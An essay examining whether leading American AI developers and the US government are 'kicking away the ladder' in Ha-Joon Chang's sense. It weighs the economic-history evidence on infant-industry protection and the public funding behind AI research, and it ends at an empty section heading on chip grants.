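# Whether leading AI developers are "kicking away the ladder": state help, rivals' access to chips and data, and Ha-Joon Chang's argument

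## Chang's argument and what it would take to apply it to AI

In his 2002 history *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang argues that almost all rich countries industrialised with the help of protection and subsidy and, once rich, pressed poorer countries to do without both. He calls this kicking away the ladder. Protection is state action, such as a tariff, that shields home producers from outside competitors. A subsidy is state help that lowers a producer's costs or raises its income.

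The same complaint can be made about artificial intelligence. A handful of American companies build the strongest models, public money paid for some of the science behind them, and those companies and the US government now influence what later entrants can buy, copy and build. Whether the complaint is fair depends on which parts of Chang's argument apply to AI, and that argument includes more than the slogan about kicking away the ladder.

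### The ladder

The economic idea behind Chang's argument is much older than he is. An infant industry is a new industry that cannot yet compete with established foreign producers but might do so after a period of support. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, made the case for this support in a 1791 report to Congress. As Chang recounts in a December 2003 report for Foreign Policy In Focus, an American think tank, Hamilton thought that foreign competition and the "forces of habit" would stop people from starting industries that could soon compete, unless the government covered the early losses. An import duty covers them indirectly by making the foreign product more expensive, so the home producer can charge more while still learning the trade. In an interview with the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2026), Chang compares this support to raising children, whom parents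 support until they can compete in the labour market.

The German economist Friedrich List started out as a free trader and picked up Hamilton's argument while in exile in the United States in the 1820s. In *National System of Political Economy* (1841), he argued that less developed economies like Germany's needed protective tariffs on manufactured goods. Chang's image comes from List, who wrote of Britain that anyone who has reached the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" so that others cannot follow. List added that a nation whose industry has grown too strong for anyone to challenge can do nothing wiser than drop its own protection, which it no longer needs, preach free trade to the rest, and announce that it has at last seen the truth.

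### Britain, then the United States

Chang's account of Britain begins in the Middle Ages, when England exported raw wool to the more advanced Low Countries and bought back finished cloth. Henry VII, who reigned from 1485, poached skilled weavers from abroad, raised duties on raw wool exports and for a time banned them. The larger change came in 1721, under Robert Walpole, the first British prime minister. Earlier trade policy had mostly aimed at capturing trade and raising revenue, whereas Walpole set out to promote manufacturing. His government cut duties on imported raw materials and refunded more of those duties to exporters, abolished export duties on most manufactures and raised duties on foreign ones. It also extended export subsidies to silk products and gunpowder, and policed the quality of textiles so that bad cloth would not damage the reputation of the rest. Chang finds these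 policies "uncannily similar" to those of Japan, Korea and Taiwan after the Second World War.

Britain kept this up for more than a century. After 1815 its manufacturers, by then confident that they could beat any competitor, pressed for free trade. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Law, which had kept out foreign grain, and abolished many tariffs on manufactures. Most of the remaining tariffs went after 1860. Following the historian Charles Kindleberger, Chang attributes the repeal less to economic theory than to an attempt to slow industrialisation on the Continent by offering its farmers a bigger market for their grain.

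The United States then followed Britain's example, against the advice of Adam Smith. Its first tariff, in 1789, was a flat 5%, and the average stayed around 12.5% until the War of 1812, when Congress doubled all tariffs to pay for it. A law of 1816 kept them near the wartime level. From then until 1945, in Chang's account, some of the highest tariffs in the world protected American manufacturers, as did the high cost of shipping goods across the ocean. Ulysses Grant, president from 1869, predicted that once America had got all it could out of protection, "it too will adopt free trade". He guessed this would take two hundred years, but it took about seventy.

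Chang's figures for average tariffs on manufactured goods, as a percentage of their value, come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 45–55 | 35–45 |
| 1875 | 0 | 40–50 |
| 1913 | 0 | 44 |
| 1925 | 5 | 37 |
| 1931 | not available | 48 |
| 1950 | 23 | 14 |

The figures for 1820 and 1875 are very approximate, but the timing is clear. Britain cut its tariffs to zero once it led the world in manufacturing, and the United States cut its tariffs from 48% to 14% once it had taken Britain's place. After losing its lead, Britain brought tariffs back on a large scale in 1932. The timing cannot show that the tariffs caused the growth, and economic historians, including Irwin (2004) in a review of the book, *Kicking Away the Ladder*, dispute that they did.

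Tariffs were also only one of several tools. German tariffs on manufactures averaged 4–6% in 1875, among the lowest in Europe, yet Prussian governments had built roads, reformed schools and financed new industries. The US federal government paid for 16% of the country's research and development in 1930 and between half and two-thirds of it in the postwar decades. In the IMF interview Chang, citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, says that the US Navy funded the first semiconductors, that the Pentagon developed the computer and the internet, and that such policies continued after 1980 "on the quiet". This part of the argument matters more for AI than tariffs do, because much of computing began with defence contracts and no language model was built behind an import duty.

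### Advice and binding rules

Chang uses the phrase "kicking away the ladder" for two rather different acts. One is giving bad advice, which hurts only those who take it. Smith and the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say told the Americans that their future lay in agriculture, but the Americans protected their factories anyway.

Britain banned high-value manufacturing in its American colonies. In the nineteenth century, "unequal treaties" with European countries and the United States capped Japan's tariffs at 5%. Those caps ended in 1911, and by 1913 Japan's average tariff on manufactures was 30%. That rise is probably the clearest evidence in the Foreign Policy In Focus report that a rule can hold back a country that wants to protect its industry. Chang sees the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which limit tariffs and subsidies, as the modern counterparts of these rules.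 After the WTO agreement, India cut its trade-weighted average tariff from 71% to 32%, and Brazil cut its own from 41% to 27%.

Loan conditions fall somewhere in between. A government can refuse a loan from the IMF or the World Bank, but a government that needs one seldom can. What a lender recommends in public may also differ from what its contracts require. Chang (2026) gives an example in *Slutet för den gamla ekonomiska ordningen är en öppning för vänstern*, the Swedish translation of an interview with the American magazine *Jacobin*. The IMF used to demand that developing countries let capital move freely across their borders, but officially changed its position after the financial crisis. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, reviewed the dozens of loan programmes that followed and found only two cases in which the IMF had allowed capital controls.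 Chang adds that a government that dislikes the World Bank's conditions can now borrow from China instead, at a higher interest rate. A rule constrains a follower less when the follower has an alternative.

Chang's argument depends less on motive than the image of kicking away the ladder implies. In 2003 he accepted that people may do it out of misinformed goodwill, because they sincerely believe that their own countries grew rich through free trade. He thought this might be worse than plain self-interest, since the self-righteous are harder to persuade. By 2026 he was less charitable, saying in an interview with the Brazilian newspaper *Valor* that rich countries defended free trade because it suited them (Lopes 2026, *Ascensão da China baixou tom de Europa e EUA*). The argument works with either motive, so someone who applies it to an AI company does not have to prove that the company's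 talk of safety or national security is insincere, and showing that the talk is sincere does not refute the argument.

### What Chang has said about AI

Chang has said little about AI, and he has not accused its leading developers of kicking away the ladder. In the *Valor* interview, he lists AI among the fields in which China has caught up with or passed the United States, and says the two are "practically side by side" in AI. Western governments have responded to China's rise with protection of their own, which Chang takes as proof of the book's main point, that they believed in free trade when it suited them. The sentence that ties AI directly to the book's thesis is Lopes's paraphrase in the introduction. Asked whether China might itself start kicking away the ladder, Chang says that this has begun in a way, and mentions Chinese firms that built infrastructure in Africa without hiring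 or training local workers. He also credits China with giving most African countries tariff-free access to its market.

In the *Jacobin* interview, Chang treats AI as a financial bubble. He calls AI the most energy-hungry technology humanity has invented, and expects the war in Iran to help burst the bubble by raising energy prices and cutting off helium, which chipmakers need. He does not discuss AI in the IMF interview, but he calls America's new industrial policy "the geriatric version of infant industry protection". He thinks most of it is badly designed and will fail.

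In List's account, Britain gave up protection and told others to do the same. Chang's argument is harder to apply to a government that openly subsidises and shields its own industry, because that government is not preaching free trade to anyone. Chang even says that Donald Trump is more honest on this point than the free traders were. Protection by a leader may be wasteful or unfair, but it counts as kicking away the ladder only when the leader also stops followers from doing the same.

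### The AI case in brief

The leading developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The ones that matter most here are the American companies OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). Their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a computer runs through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the examples well. These examples, called training data, are books, web pages, computer code, images and, increasingly, text that other models have written. The processing power used is called compute. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which a developer needs both to train a model and to run it for customers.

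Some developers keep a finished model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own machines and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A newcomer can adapt an open-weight model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, while one who starts from nothing has to find the chips, the data and the money. *AI and the Future of Industry*, a policy brief of April 2026, describes a market for AI development that is growing more concentrated and more capital-intensive, and so harder to enter. The brief also lists the obstacles developing countries face in adopting AI in industry: weak infrastructure, too few skilled people, lack of finance and restricted access to data.

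### Four tests

Chang's charge fits the leading developers if four things are true.

1. State help: the developers had help from the state, and it mattered to their rise.
2. Denial: the developers, or their government, now urge or impose rules that deny the same help to others.
3. Same actor: whoever received the help is also whoever now denies it.
4. Benefit: the followers would do better with the help than without it.

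The state-help part of the argument depends largely on whether the help mattered. A grant counts for a lot if the company would otherwise have started later, stayed smaller or never existed. Public spending that served everybody counts for less. The Pentagon's work on the internet, for example, helped every AI company in the world, including those in Beijing, so it cannot by itself explain why some are ahead.

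The denial condition is hard to apply because the leader must deny others the same help it received. The clearest case would be an American official who tells another government to stop subsidising its own AI industry, or writes that demand into a trade deal. A company that asks Congress for cheap electricity has not denied anyone anything. A company that asks for strict regulation may make life harder for newcomers, but not in the way List described, since Britain preached less government.

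The same-actor test, whether the actor that climbed the ladder also kicked it away, is the hardest to apply to AI. Chang writes about countries, and the British state raised tariffs, later abolished them, and promoted free trade abroad, so it was clearly the same actor throughout. In AI, companies received much of the state help, but a government may be the one denying rivals access. The US government decides which advanced chips can leave the country through export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or services go to foreign users. In other cases, the state paid for research decades ago, and a company founded in 2015 or 2021 now writes the contract terms that forbid rivals to learn from its models.

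One way to deal with this is to treat the US government and American companies as a single actor. The test is then about as easy to pass as it was for Britain, but companies that lobbied against a rule share the blame equally with those that lobbied for it. Judging each company separately avoids that problem but makes the test harder to pass, because a company cannot bind foreign governments and can only ask its own government to do so.

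In Chang's history, the pressure for free trade in Britain after 1815 came from manufacturers who had grown up behind tariffs, and Parliament eventually gave them what they wanted. This suggests that a company is kicking away the ladder if it had state help and then either asked its government for a rule that holds others back or wrote such a rule into its own contracts. If the government imposes the rule over the company's objections, the complaint is against the government. This reading seems closest to what Chang describes, and it allows the answer to differ between companies.

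The benefit test is the one critics of AI companies are most likely to skip. Chang tells Lopes that protection is bad in the short run, because consumers pay more, and that it works only if the protected firms use the time to invest and raise their productivity, which past governments had to press them to do. He thinks some developing countries might do well to follow Switzerland or Hong Kong instead of Walpole or Hamilton. Switzerland needed little protection because it was close to the technological frontier from the start.

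Chang also argues that a country further behind the leader needs more protection to get the same effect. In the late nineteenth century American tariffs averaged over 40%, when income per head was already about three-quarters of Britain's. India's tariff was 71%, but its income per head was about one-fifteenth of America's, so Chang concludes in the Foreign Policy In Focus report that India's tariff was, if anything, the milder of the two. By that logic a Kenyan or Brazilian AI industry would need a great deal of help, perhaps more than is worth paying for, while a Chinese industry that Chang himself calls nearly level with the American one would need little. The difficulty of entry that *AI and the Future of Industry* describes shows why followers might want support, but not whether support would work.

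### Withholding, copying and the cost of entry

People often use Chang's phrase for three other things that leaders do to followers. All three can harm followers, but each has to meet the tests in its own way.

A leading country can withhold technology by refusing to sell a machine or a chip or to share a design, as Britain did when it banned exports of machinery. This deprives the follower of an input but leaves its government free to tax imports, pay subsidies and train engineers. It may even shield the follower's producers from foreign competition, as a tariff would. Followers can withhold goods too, as Henry VII did when he restricted exports of raw wool while England was still behind, to deprive weavers in the Low Countries of material. Refusing to sell chips is therefore different from telling a government that it may not support its own chipmakers, and it does not count as kicking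 away the ladder in Chang's sense merely because the leading country does it.

Bans on copying come closer to Chang's argument. Chang (2002), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a short article based on the book, counts strong patent law among the "good institutions" that rich countries demand of poor ones. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and did without one until 1912. Both resisted international pressure and, as Chang puts it, freely "stole" technologies from abroad. Chang wants developing countries to have looser intellectual property rules for the same reason he wants them to have tariffs. A ban on copying therefore fits the argument if those who impose it copied a lot on their own way up. In AI, the question arises over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and over the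 books and web pages on which the leading developers trained their own models.

Raising the cost of entry is the hardest of the three to fit into Chang's argument. An entry barrier is a cost or rule that a newcomer must meet and that established firms do not face, or bear more easily. A safety rule might apply to every developer and still be harder for a start-up with twenty employees to meet than for Google. Chang never discusses such rules, but he makes a similar argument about institutions. Poor countries now face demands for a professional civil service, a central bank and patent law, all of which are expensive to set up and run. The United States did not recruit federal officials by competitive examination until after 1883 and had no central bank until 1913. Britain in 1820 was somewhat richer than India was in 2002 and had neither of these things, nor an income tax, nor votes for all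 men. Chang sees requiring poor countries to meet today's standards from the start, when the leaders took generations to reach them, as another way of kicking away the ladder.

Chang's argument applies only partly to AI safety rules. A country without a central bank harms mostly itself, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model may harm people who have no connection to it. That is a reason to hold latecomers to today's safety standard even if the leading developers once operated without it.

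## Whether economic history supports Chang

Chang's complaint fails if protection and subsidies did nothing for Britain or the United States, because followers would then lose nothing when someone takes those tools away. The benefit test therefore depends on history. Few economic historians deny that the rich countries used these policies, but long before Chang wrote, historians were arguing about whether the policies made those countries rich.

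### How protection is meant to pay for itself

Suppose a foreign mill sells cloth at 100 a bolt. A new mill at home, with inexperienced workers and badly adjusted machines, spends 130 a bolt on its first 100,000 bolts. As the workers get faster and the managers learn which machines break, its costs fall to 120 a bolt for the next 100,000, 110 for the 100,000 after that, and then 100, the same as the foreign mill. Nobody will pay more than 100 while the foreign cloth is on sale, so the home mill loses 30 a bolt, then 20, then 10, for a total of 6 million before it breaks even. The foreign mill's only advantage may be that it made its first 300,000 bolts earlier.

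A 30% tariff raises the price of the foreign cloth to 130, so the home mill can also charge 130 and cover its costs from the first day. Its customers pay 9 million more for those 300,000 bolts than they would have paid for the foreign cloth without the tariff. Of that, 6 million covers the mill's losses and 3 million is profit. A subsidy of 6 million would have been cheaper for customers, but the treasury would have had to fund it. Chang points out that most nineteenth-century states had no income tax and small budgets, which made tariffs a far more important tool then than they are now.

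The scheme can leave a mill with no foreign rival and so less reason to cut its costs, and a high price may let in small, badly run mills that never improve. Tailors pay more for cloth and sell fewer coats.

Economists have two old tests for whether protecting an industry is justified. In 1848, John Stuart Mill accepted protection only as a temporary measure, for an industry that suited the country and could in time do without help. The Irish economist Charles Bastable added that the later gains must also make up for the earlier losses.

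Suppose protection costs a country 10 a year for five years and then yields 8 a year forever. Money is worth less the later it arrives, so both streams have to be discounted to today's value. At a discount rate of 10%, the cost is worth about 37.9 today and the gain about 49.7, so the industry passes Bastable's test. At 20%, the cost is worth 29.9 and the gain only 16.1, so it fails. The break-even rate is about 12.5%.

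The general rule is short. If protection costs C a year for n years and then yields G a year for ever, and the discount rate is r, it pays when G/C is greater than (1 + r)ⁿ − 1. The number of years matters enormously because it sits in the exponent. Chang (2012), in *Industrial Policy*, a paper on whether Africa can follow the same path, says that Japanese carmakers needed 40 years to break into the world market and that Nokia's electronics business needed 17 years to make any profit. With a cost of 10 a year, the yearly gain needed to break even is:

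| Years of protection | At 3% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| 17 | 6.5 | 40.5 | 212 |
| 40 | 22.6 | 443 | about 14,700 |

The table undervalues a success like Japanese cars, because a real industry's gains may grow for decades. Still, long protection is worth its cost only if the state is patient and can borrow cheaply, or if the industry ends up very large.

If an industry passes both tests, private investors should be willing to cover the early losses themselves, as they do for many start-ups, so the case for government help also needs a reason why they wouldn't. The usual reason is that investors would not collect all of the gain, because workers trained at the first mill leave for the second and rivals copy methods the first mill paid to develop. Another is that the country's banks may be too weak to lend for ten years at a time. Chang adds that some industries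 are worth starting only if others start at the same time, which no single firm can arrange.

### Studying only the winners

Douglas Irwin, an economic historian at Dartmouth College, objects that Chang found tariffs in countries that grew rich in the nineteenth century but did not look at countries that stayed poor, which may have had tariffs as high or higher. Irwin compares this with a doctor who studies only people who lived long, finds that some of them smoked, and never checks whether smoking was more common among those who died young. Chang's own tariff table gives the objection some support. In 1913 the average tariff on manufactures was 41% in Spain, 9% in Switzerland and 4% in the Netherlands, and Spain was by far the poorest of the three.

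Irwin also thinks Chang credits tariffs with growth that had other causes. The United States started out with high literacy, widely distributed land, stable government and a large internal market in which goods and workers moved freely. Irwin argues that with these advantages it would have grown even under very inefficient trade policies. He also cites the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who found that America overtook Britain in income per head largely by raising productivity in services, which weakens the argument that protecting factories drove American growth. Irwin repeated his argument in the IMF's magazine in 2023.

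Chang has answered such objections piecemeal, mostly in replies to other critics. Chang (2007), in *Did you actually read the book?*, says that the argument never depended on a few striking cases. Chang argues that virtually every country that succeeded over the past two centuries departed from free-market policy, most of them through protection. The rest did so in other ways. The Swiss and the Dutch did without patents, and Singapore built state-owned enterprises that produce 30% of its GDP. Chang questions whether a rule can stand if every relevant case is an exception to it.

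In the same reply, Chang says that protection is usually necessary for development but not sufficient. This is a better answer to Irwin than the one about exceptions. The comparison with smoking works against the claim that tariffs are enough to make a country rich, but it works less well against the claim that countries seldom get rich without them, because a poor country with high tariffs may have lacked something else. To refute that second claim, a critic has to find countries that got rich without tariffs, and Chang concedes only a few, such as Switzerland.

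A claim of this kind is also easy to satisfy. Most nineteenth-century governments relied heavily on customs duties for revenue, so the successful economies would have had tariffs whether or not tariffs did any good. Once patents and state firms count as well, it is hard to imagine a rich country that would not qualify. Mehdi Shafaeddin's paper for the UN's trade and development body, *How Did Developed Countries Industrialize?*, has the same weakness. Shafaeddin examines mainly Britain and the United States, finds infant-industry protection in each, and calls it a fallacy that they could have industrialised without it. The record shows that both industrialised with protection, which does not establish that they needed it.

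Chang's other evidence is the developing world's own record. In *The real lesson for developing countries*, he notes that income per head there grew by 3% a year between 1960 and 1980, when governments intervened heavily, and by 1.5% between 1980 and 2000, after many had opened up. The development economist William Easterly replied that growth between 1983 and 2008 was as fast as in the earlier period. In a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books, Chang objected that Easterly's dates leave out the recession of the early 1980s and rely on China and India, which never embraced neoliberalism. Easterly answered that both had become much more neoliberal. Both men are right about China and India, which liberalised a great deal but kept a great deal of state control, so neither can count them as clear support.

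Irwin's last complaint is that nobody is really preventing poor countries from protecting their industries. World trade rules allow tariffs that promote development, and many governments have stopped using them because past attempts went badly. By 2012 Chang partly agreed, writing in the paper on Africa that people should not exaggerate the WTO's limits, since most low-income countries have no binding ceiling on their tariffs and the poorest may still subsidise exports. Loan conditions and bilateral treaties restrict poor countries more than WTO rules do.

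### Tariffs and growth before 1914

Economists have tried to rely less on the choice of cases by comparing many countries at once. In 2000, Kevin O'Rourke found that among ten countries between 1875 and 1914, those with higher average tariffs grew faster, after allowing for the tendency of poorer countries to catch up. In 2004, Michael Clemens and Jeffrey Williamson extended the comparison to 35 countries and to the late twentieth century, and found that high tariffs went with fast growth before the Second World War and with slow growth after it. They attribute the change partly to trading partners' policies, because a country that shuts out imports loses less when its partners have closed their markets too.

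Irwin replied to the early versions of this work in 2002 that some of the high tariffs were not meant to be protective. Argentina and Canada taxed imports to fund their governments, and they grew quickly because they had empty land and attracted foreign capital and settlers. Sibylle Lehmann and O'Rourke then examined each kind of tariff separately in ten relatively developed countries between 1875 and 1913. Tariffs on industrial goods went with faster growth. Tariffs on farm goods tended to go with slower growth, though this result was often too weak to be sure of, and tariffs meant only to raise revenue made no difference. Chang takes this as an answer to Irwin, and it at least fits the theory, which concerns manufacturing rather than farming.

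Chang went further in the 2009 letter, citing the same study as proof that most of these countries protected industry "far more than agriculture". Easterly found that, of the ten countries, only Australia fitted that description. Three others protected industry somewhat more, two protected agriculture somewhat more, and four were tied or mixed. Easterly read the study more carefully on this point.

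The correlation between industrial tariffs and growth may still reflect the effect of economic conditions on tariffs, rather than the effect of tariffs on growth. In *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, Alexander Klein and Christopher Meissner (2024) report a critique by Moritz Schularick and Solomos Solomou, who found that the link was strongest in the 1880s and thought that the wider economic climate explained it. Many tariffs of the time were specific, meaning a fixed sum per unit, so their percentage rates rose automatically when prices fell. A one-dollar tariff on a five-dollar import is 20%, but it becomes 25% if the price falls to four dollars. Prices fell in the slump of the 1870s, which had raised tariff rates by 1880, and Germany and France raised tariffs further in response to the depression. The world economy then recovered.

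Klein and Meissner also mention a study by Antonio Tena-Junguito, which found that tariffs slowed productivity growth in poor countries and raised it in richer ones. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with Chang's view that countries further behind should have more protection.

### French cotton and American tinplate

A better test would be protection that varied between places for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. Réka Juhász found one in the Napoleonic Wars. Napoleon tried to close the Continent to British goods, including cheap yarn from Britain's new spinning machines. Smugglers still brought goods in, but by longer routes that avoided the Channel, so delivery costs rose much more in the north of the French Empire than in the south. Nobody had planned this as industrial policy, and the most protected regions had not lobbied for it.

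Juhász (2018) found that French regions where British yarn became harder to get increased their machine-spinning capacity more than regions that stayed exposed to it. They kept their lead in mechanised spinning after the peace, and had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the century. A temporary shock had produced a lasting industry, as Hamilton and List would have predicted. This is probably the cleanest evidence that infant-industry protection can work. It does not show that France as a whole came out ahead, because a comparison of regions leaves out the higher yarn prices that everyone paid. France also went on banning most foreign cotton goods for decades after 1815, so the mills were still largely protected from British competition at home.

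Irwin's study of American tinplate examines whether the gain from protection repaid the cost, which Juhász's design cannot show. Tinplate is thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin, used for cans and roofs. In the 1880s Americans bought nearly all of theirs from Wales. In 1890 Congress more than doubled the duty, from 1 cent a pound to 2.2 cents. The law also included an unusual condition that most tinplate would enter duty-free from 1897 unless American output had reached a third of imports by then. Production grew quickly, and within a decade the industry supplied most of the home market.

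Supporters of tariffs have cited the case ever since. American mills had been at a disadvantage mainly because they paid more for iron and steel than Welsh mills did, and that gap was closing anyway. Irwin estimated that without the higher duty the industry would have appeared about ten years later, and that buyers paid more in the meantime than the head start was worth. Tinplate therefore passes Mill's test but fails Bastable's. Irwin found little sign that the mills learned much by producing, though they did benefit from British know-how. Keith Head, however, found some learning in American steel rails.

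### American manufacturing as a whole

Klein and Meissner provide the most detailed test of Chang's best-known example, the United States after the Civil War. They copied about 8,300 lines of official tariff records from between 1869 and 1900 and matched them to census figures for some 80 industries in each state up to 1909, which gave them 6,783 observations. They then tested whether output per worker in each state's industries was lower or higher after a decade that began with a high tariff.

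If strong industries were better at getting tariffs out of Congress, a simple comparison would make it seem that the tariffs had caused the strength. Klein and Meissner avoided this problem by using the same specific tariffs that confuse the comparisons between countries. When the foreign price of a good changed, its tariff changed as a percentage of that price, for reasons American lobbyists didn't control. Klein and Meissner used only those changes to estimate the effect of tariffs.

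They found that tariffs lowered output per worker. Their main estimate implies that cutting the average tariff from 31% to about 18.5% would have raised output per worker by more than half, from $1,635 a year to $2,541. Higher tariffs also raised the number of workers and factories but made the average factory smaller, which suggests that protection allowed small, unproductive firms to enter. The direction of the effect on output per worker is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. The simple comparison gave an effect about a thirteenth as large. Lobbying may account for some of that gap, but estimates of this kind can also swing widely when price movements explain only part of the change in tariffs.

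Some of the detail favours Chang. Klein and Meissner looked separately at what they call the industries of the second industrial revolution, including electrical equipment, machinery, bicycles and modern chemicals. These were the closest America had to infant industries, and in them higher tariffs were associated with higher output per worker. The estimated effect is again very large, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Emma Salomon notes in *Tariffs and US Labor Productivity* (2025), a summary published by the NBER, which also issued the paper, that the margin of error is wide. The result also doesn't hold across the whole group, as chemicals and petroleum, taken by themselves, show a negative effect.

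Those young industries produced only 6% of manufacturing output in 1880 and about 8% in 1909, so gains there could not make up for losses elsewhere. They also had less protection, with an average tariff of about 18%, against 31% for all industries. In 1870 the highest rates went to tobacco, clothing, food and textiles. Woollen goods had an average duty of nearly 70% in 1870 and 94% in 1900, which is hard to describe as infant-industry protection. Klein and Meissner found no evidence that any branch of the government had a plan for particular industries. Members of Congress traded votes, and tariffs could more or less be bought.

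The best-supported part of Chang's argument is that the leading economies used tariffs heavily. Britain's were higher than those of supposedly interventionist France throughout the first half of the nineteenth century, according to a study by the historian John Nye that Chang cites. But American tariffs were only partly an infant-industry policy. Although Hamilton wrote the theory, later tariffs had much to do with wartime revenue and with what woollen mill owners wanted.

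Klein and Meissner's results are also consistent with one version of Chang's claim. They measured output per worker inside manufacturing, and a tariff could lower that and still make the country richer if it moved people off farms and into factories where they produced more. Chungeun Yoon, in a simulation of the American economy that Klein and Meissner discuss, found that tariffs raised manufacturing output by more than 20% but barely changed the sector's productivity. Whether the larger sector was worth having depends on what its workers would otherwise have done and whether factories benefited the rest of the economy. Nobody has measured that convincingly for the nineteenth century.

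### South Korea

South Korea is the strongest case for deliberate policy. In 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government began a drive to build heavy industry, partly out of fear that the United States would withdraw its troops and leave the country to arm itself. The government directed cheap loans and tax breaks to steel and other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The drive ended in 1979, when Park was assassinated. Because it started and stopped abruptly, the economist Nathan Lane could compare the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturers before, during and after it.

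Lane found that the targeted industries grew faster than the others, became stronger exporters and kept their advantage after the support ended. Firms that bought steel or chemicals from them also did better. This is close to what Mill's test requires, and the benefit to customers is one of the spillovers that can justify state help. But Lane's comparison shows only how the favoured industries did relative to the rest, some of which may have done worse because the cheap credit went elsewhere. It is not a full account of costs and gains like Irwin's for tinplate.

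Lane, Juhász and the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik have since reviewed the field in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*. They conclude that the older research was mostly correlational and hard to interpret, and that the newer, better-designed work is on the whole more favourable to industrial policy. Two of the three wrote leading studies of the newer kind, so their good opinion of it is to be expected. They also stress that results depend heavily on the setting, and the contrast between Korean shipyards and American wool supports this.

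None of this establishes Chang's strong claim that America would not have developed as it did without protection. It is now fairly well established that protection can create a lasting industry. How often the benefits justify the costs is still disputed, and the best American evidence suggests that they don't.

### When protection worked

South Korea and Taiwan attached conditions to the help they gave companies. According to Wade (2023), a political economist at the London School of Economics, new producers in strategic industries could charge high prices at home, but they had to use the extra profit to break into export markets and had a fixed time to reach world levels of price and quality before the protection ended. Exporting was a useful test because foreign customers can tell whether a sheltered firm is improving more easily than a ministry can. The time limits were not always short.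 Hyundai's car business, as Chang reminded Easterly, had decades of import bans, tariffs and export subsidies before it succeeded abroad.

Conditions like these need a state that can enforce them. In *Industrial Policy*, Chang says that leaders must want industry, officials must carry out the leaders' aims, and the government must be able to refuse businesses that lobby or bribe it. Gilded Age America fell short on the last requirement. Wade doubts whether the United States could manage the Korean arrangement even now. Irwin worries about poorer countries, where a government that answers to nobody can keep a bad policy going for far longer than Congress could. Chang accepts that industrial policies sometimes decay into red tape and corruption, but does not think a country has to wait for excellent officials before trying them. South Korea sent its officials to Pakistan and the Philippines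 for extra training until the late 1960s.

The countries that caught up successfully also kept out foreign goods while still taking in foreign knowledge. Irwin points out against Chang that high-tariff America stayed open to immigrants, capital and technology, and that its firms competed fiercely in a huge home market. Chang himself writes that when the leading countries banned the emigration of skilled workers or the export of machines, the countries catching up hired the workers anyway, smuggled the machines and spied on the factories. American tinplate makers, too, gained more from British technique than from their own practice. A tariff could keep out imports while a new firm became established, but it was of little use to a country that could not learn how to make the product.

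## Public money behind the leading American developers

American governments helped AI by paying for early research, giving chipmakers grants, exempting data centres from tax, buying AI services and leasing out federal land. Much of this help went to organisations other than today's leading developers, and some of it arrived only after those developers were ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic never needed the tariffs that Hamilton wanted for new factories, because no foreign company was selling a better chatbot when they started.

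Money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google is private finance, not state help, even when the investor gets tax breaks, because the investors expect shares and a loyal customer in return. Microsoft has put over $13 billion into OpenAI and holds 27% of it, according to The Blaze, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Part of this kind of investment comes as cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time in the investor's own data centres.

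### Research before there was an industry

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at a Cornell laboratory in the late 1950s. Neural networks went in and out of fashion over the following decades, but Geoffrey Hinton kept working on them. He moved to Toronto in 1987, partly to avoid depending on American military money, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported him there. In 2004 the institute provided a few hundred thousand dollars for Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others to work together on neural networks, which most computer scientists then considered a dead end.

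In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network on two gaming graphics cards and easily won a photograph-labelling contest. Google bought their three-person company the next year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

Public money also helped make graphics cards useful for AI. At Stanford, Ian Buck developed a language for running general calculations on them, with some funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Buck then joined Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, the software that most AI researchers came to use. DARPA also paid for work at Berkeley on the FinFET, a transistor design that chipmakers later used in most advanced chips.

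The economist Mariana Mazzucato, whom Chang cites on the Pentagon and the computer, built *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) on cases like these. Mazzucato argues that the state does more than fill small gaps left by private investors, because it funds uncertain work 15 or 20 years before there is a product, and venture capitalists invest later. Mazzucato's best-known example is the iPhone, which combined the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and a voice assistant, all developed with some public funding. Google's founders worked on search at Stanford with help from a National Science Foundation grant. Since the public carried the early risk, Mazzucato thinks it should receive part of the profits, for instance through royalties or shares.

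Alberto Mingardi and Deirdre McCloskey reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that modern governments spend so much, on so many things, that public money turns up in the history of almost any technology. Its presence does not prove that the technology needed it. Companies and their customers created online shopping, which the military researchers who built the internet's forerunner were not trying to do. Their argument resembles Irwin's complaint that Chang looked only at countries that grew rich.

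Private laboratories also did important work on neural networks. LeCun's team at Bell Labs, then part of the telephone company AT&T, built one that read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Once graphics cards were fast enough, neural networks would probably have succeeded even without the Canadian grants, though probably later and perhaps with different people in charge.

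Mazzucato has the stronger argument about the industry's origin, because a few small grants kept alive a field that companies mostly ignored. Her critics are right that the grants did not favor today's leaders, because researchers published the results and anyone could use them. DeepSeek in Hangzhou benefits from Hinton's work as much as OpenAI does. Newcomers can still use the older research, although the leading companies now publish much less about their own methods.

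### Chip grants and a tax credit OpenAI wanted

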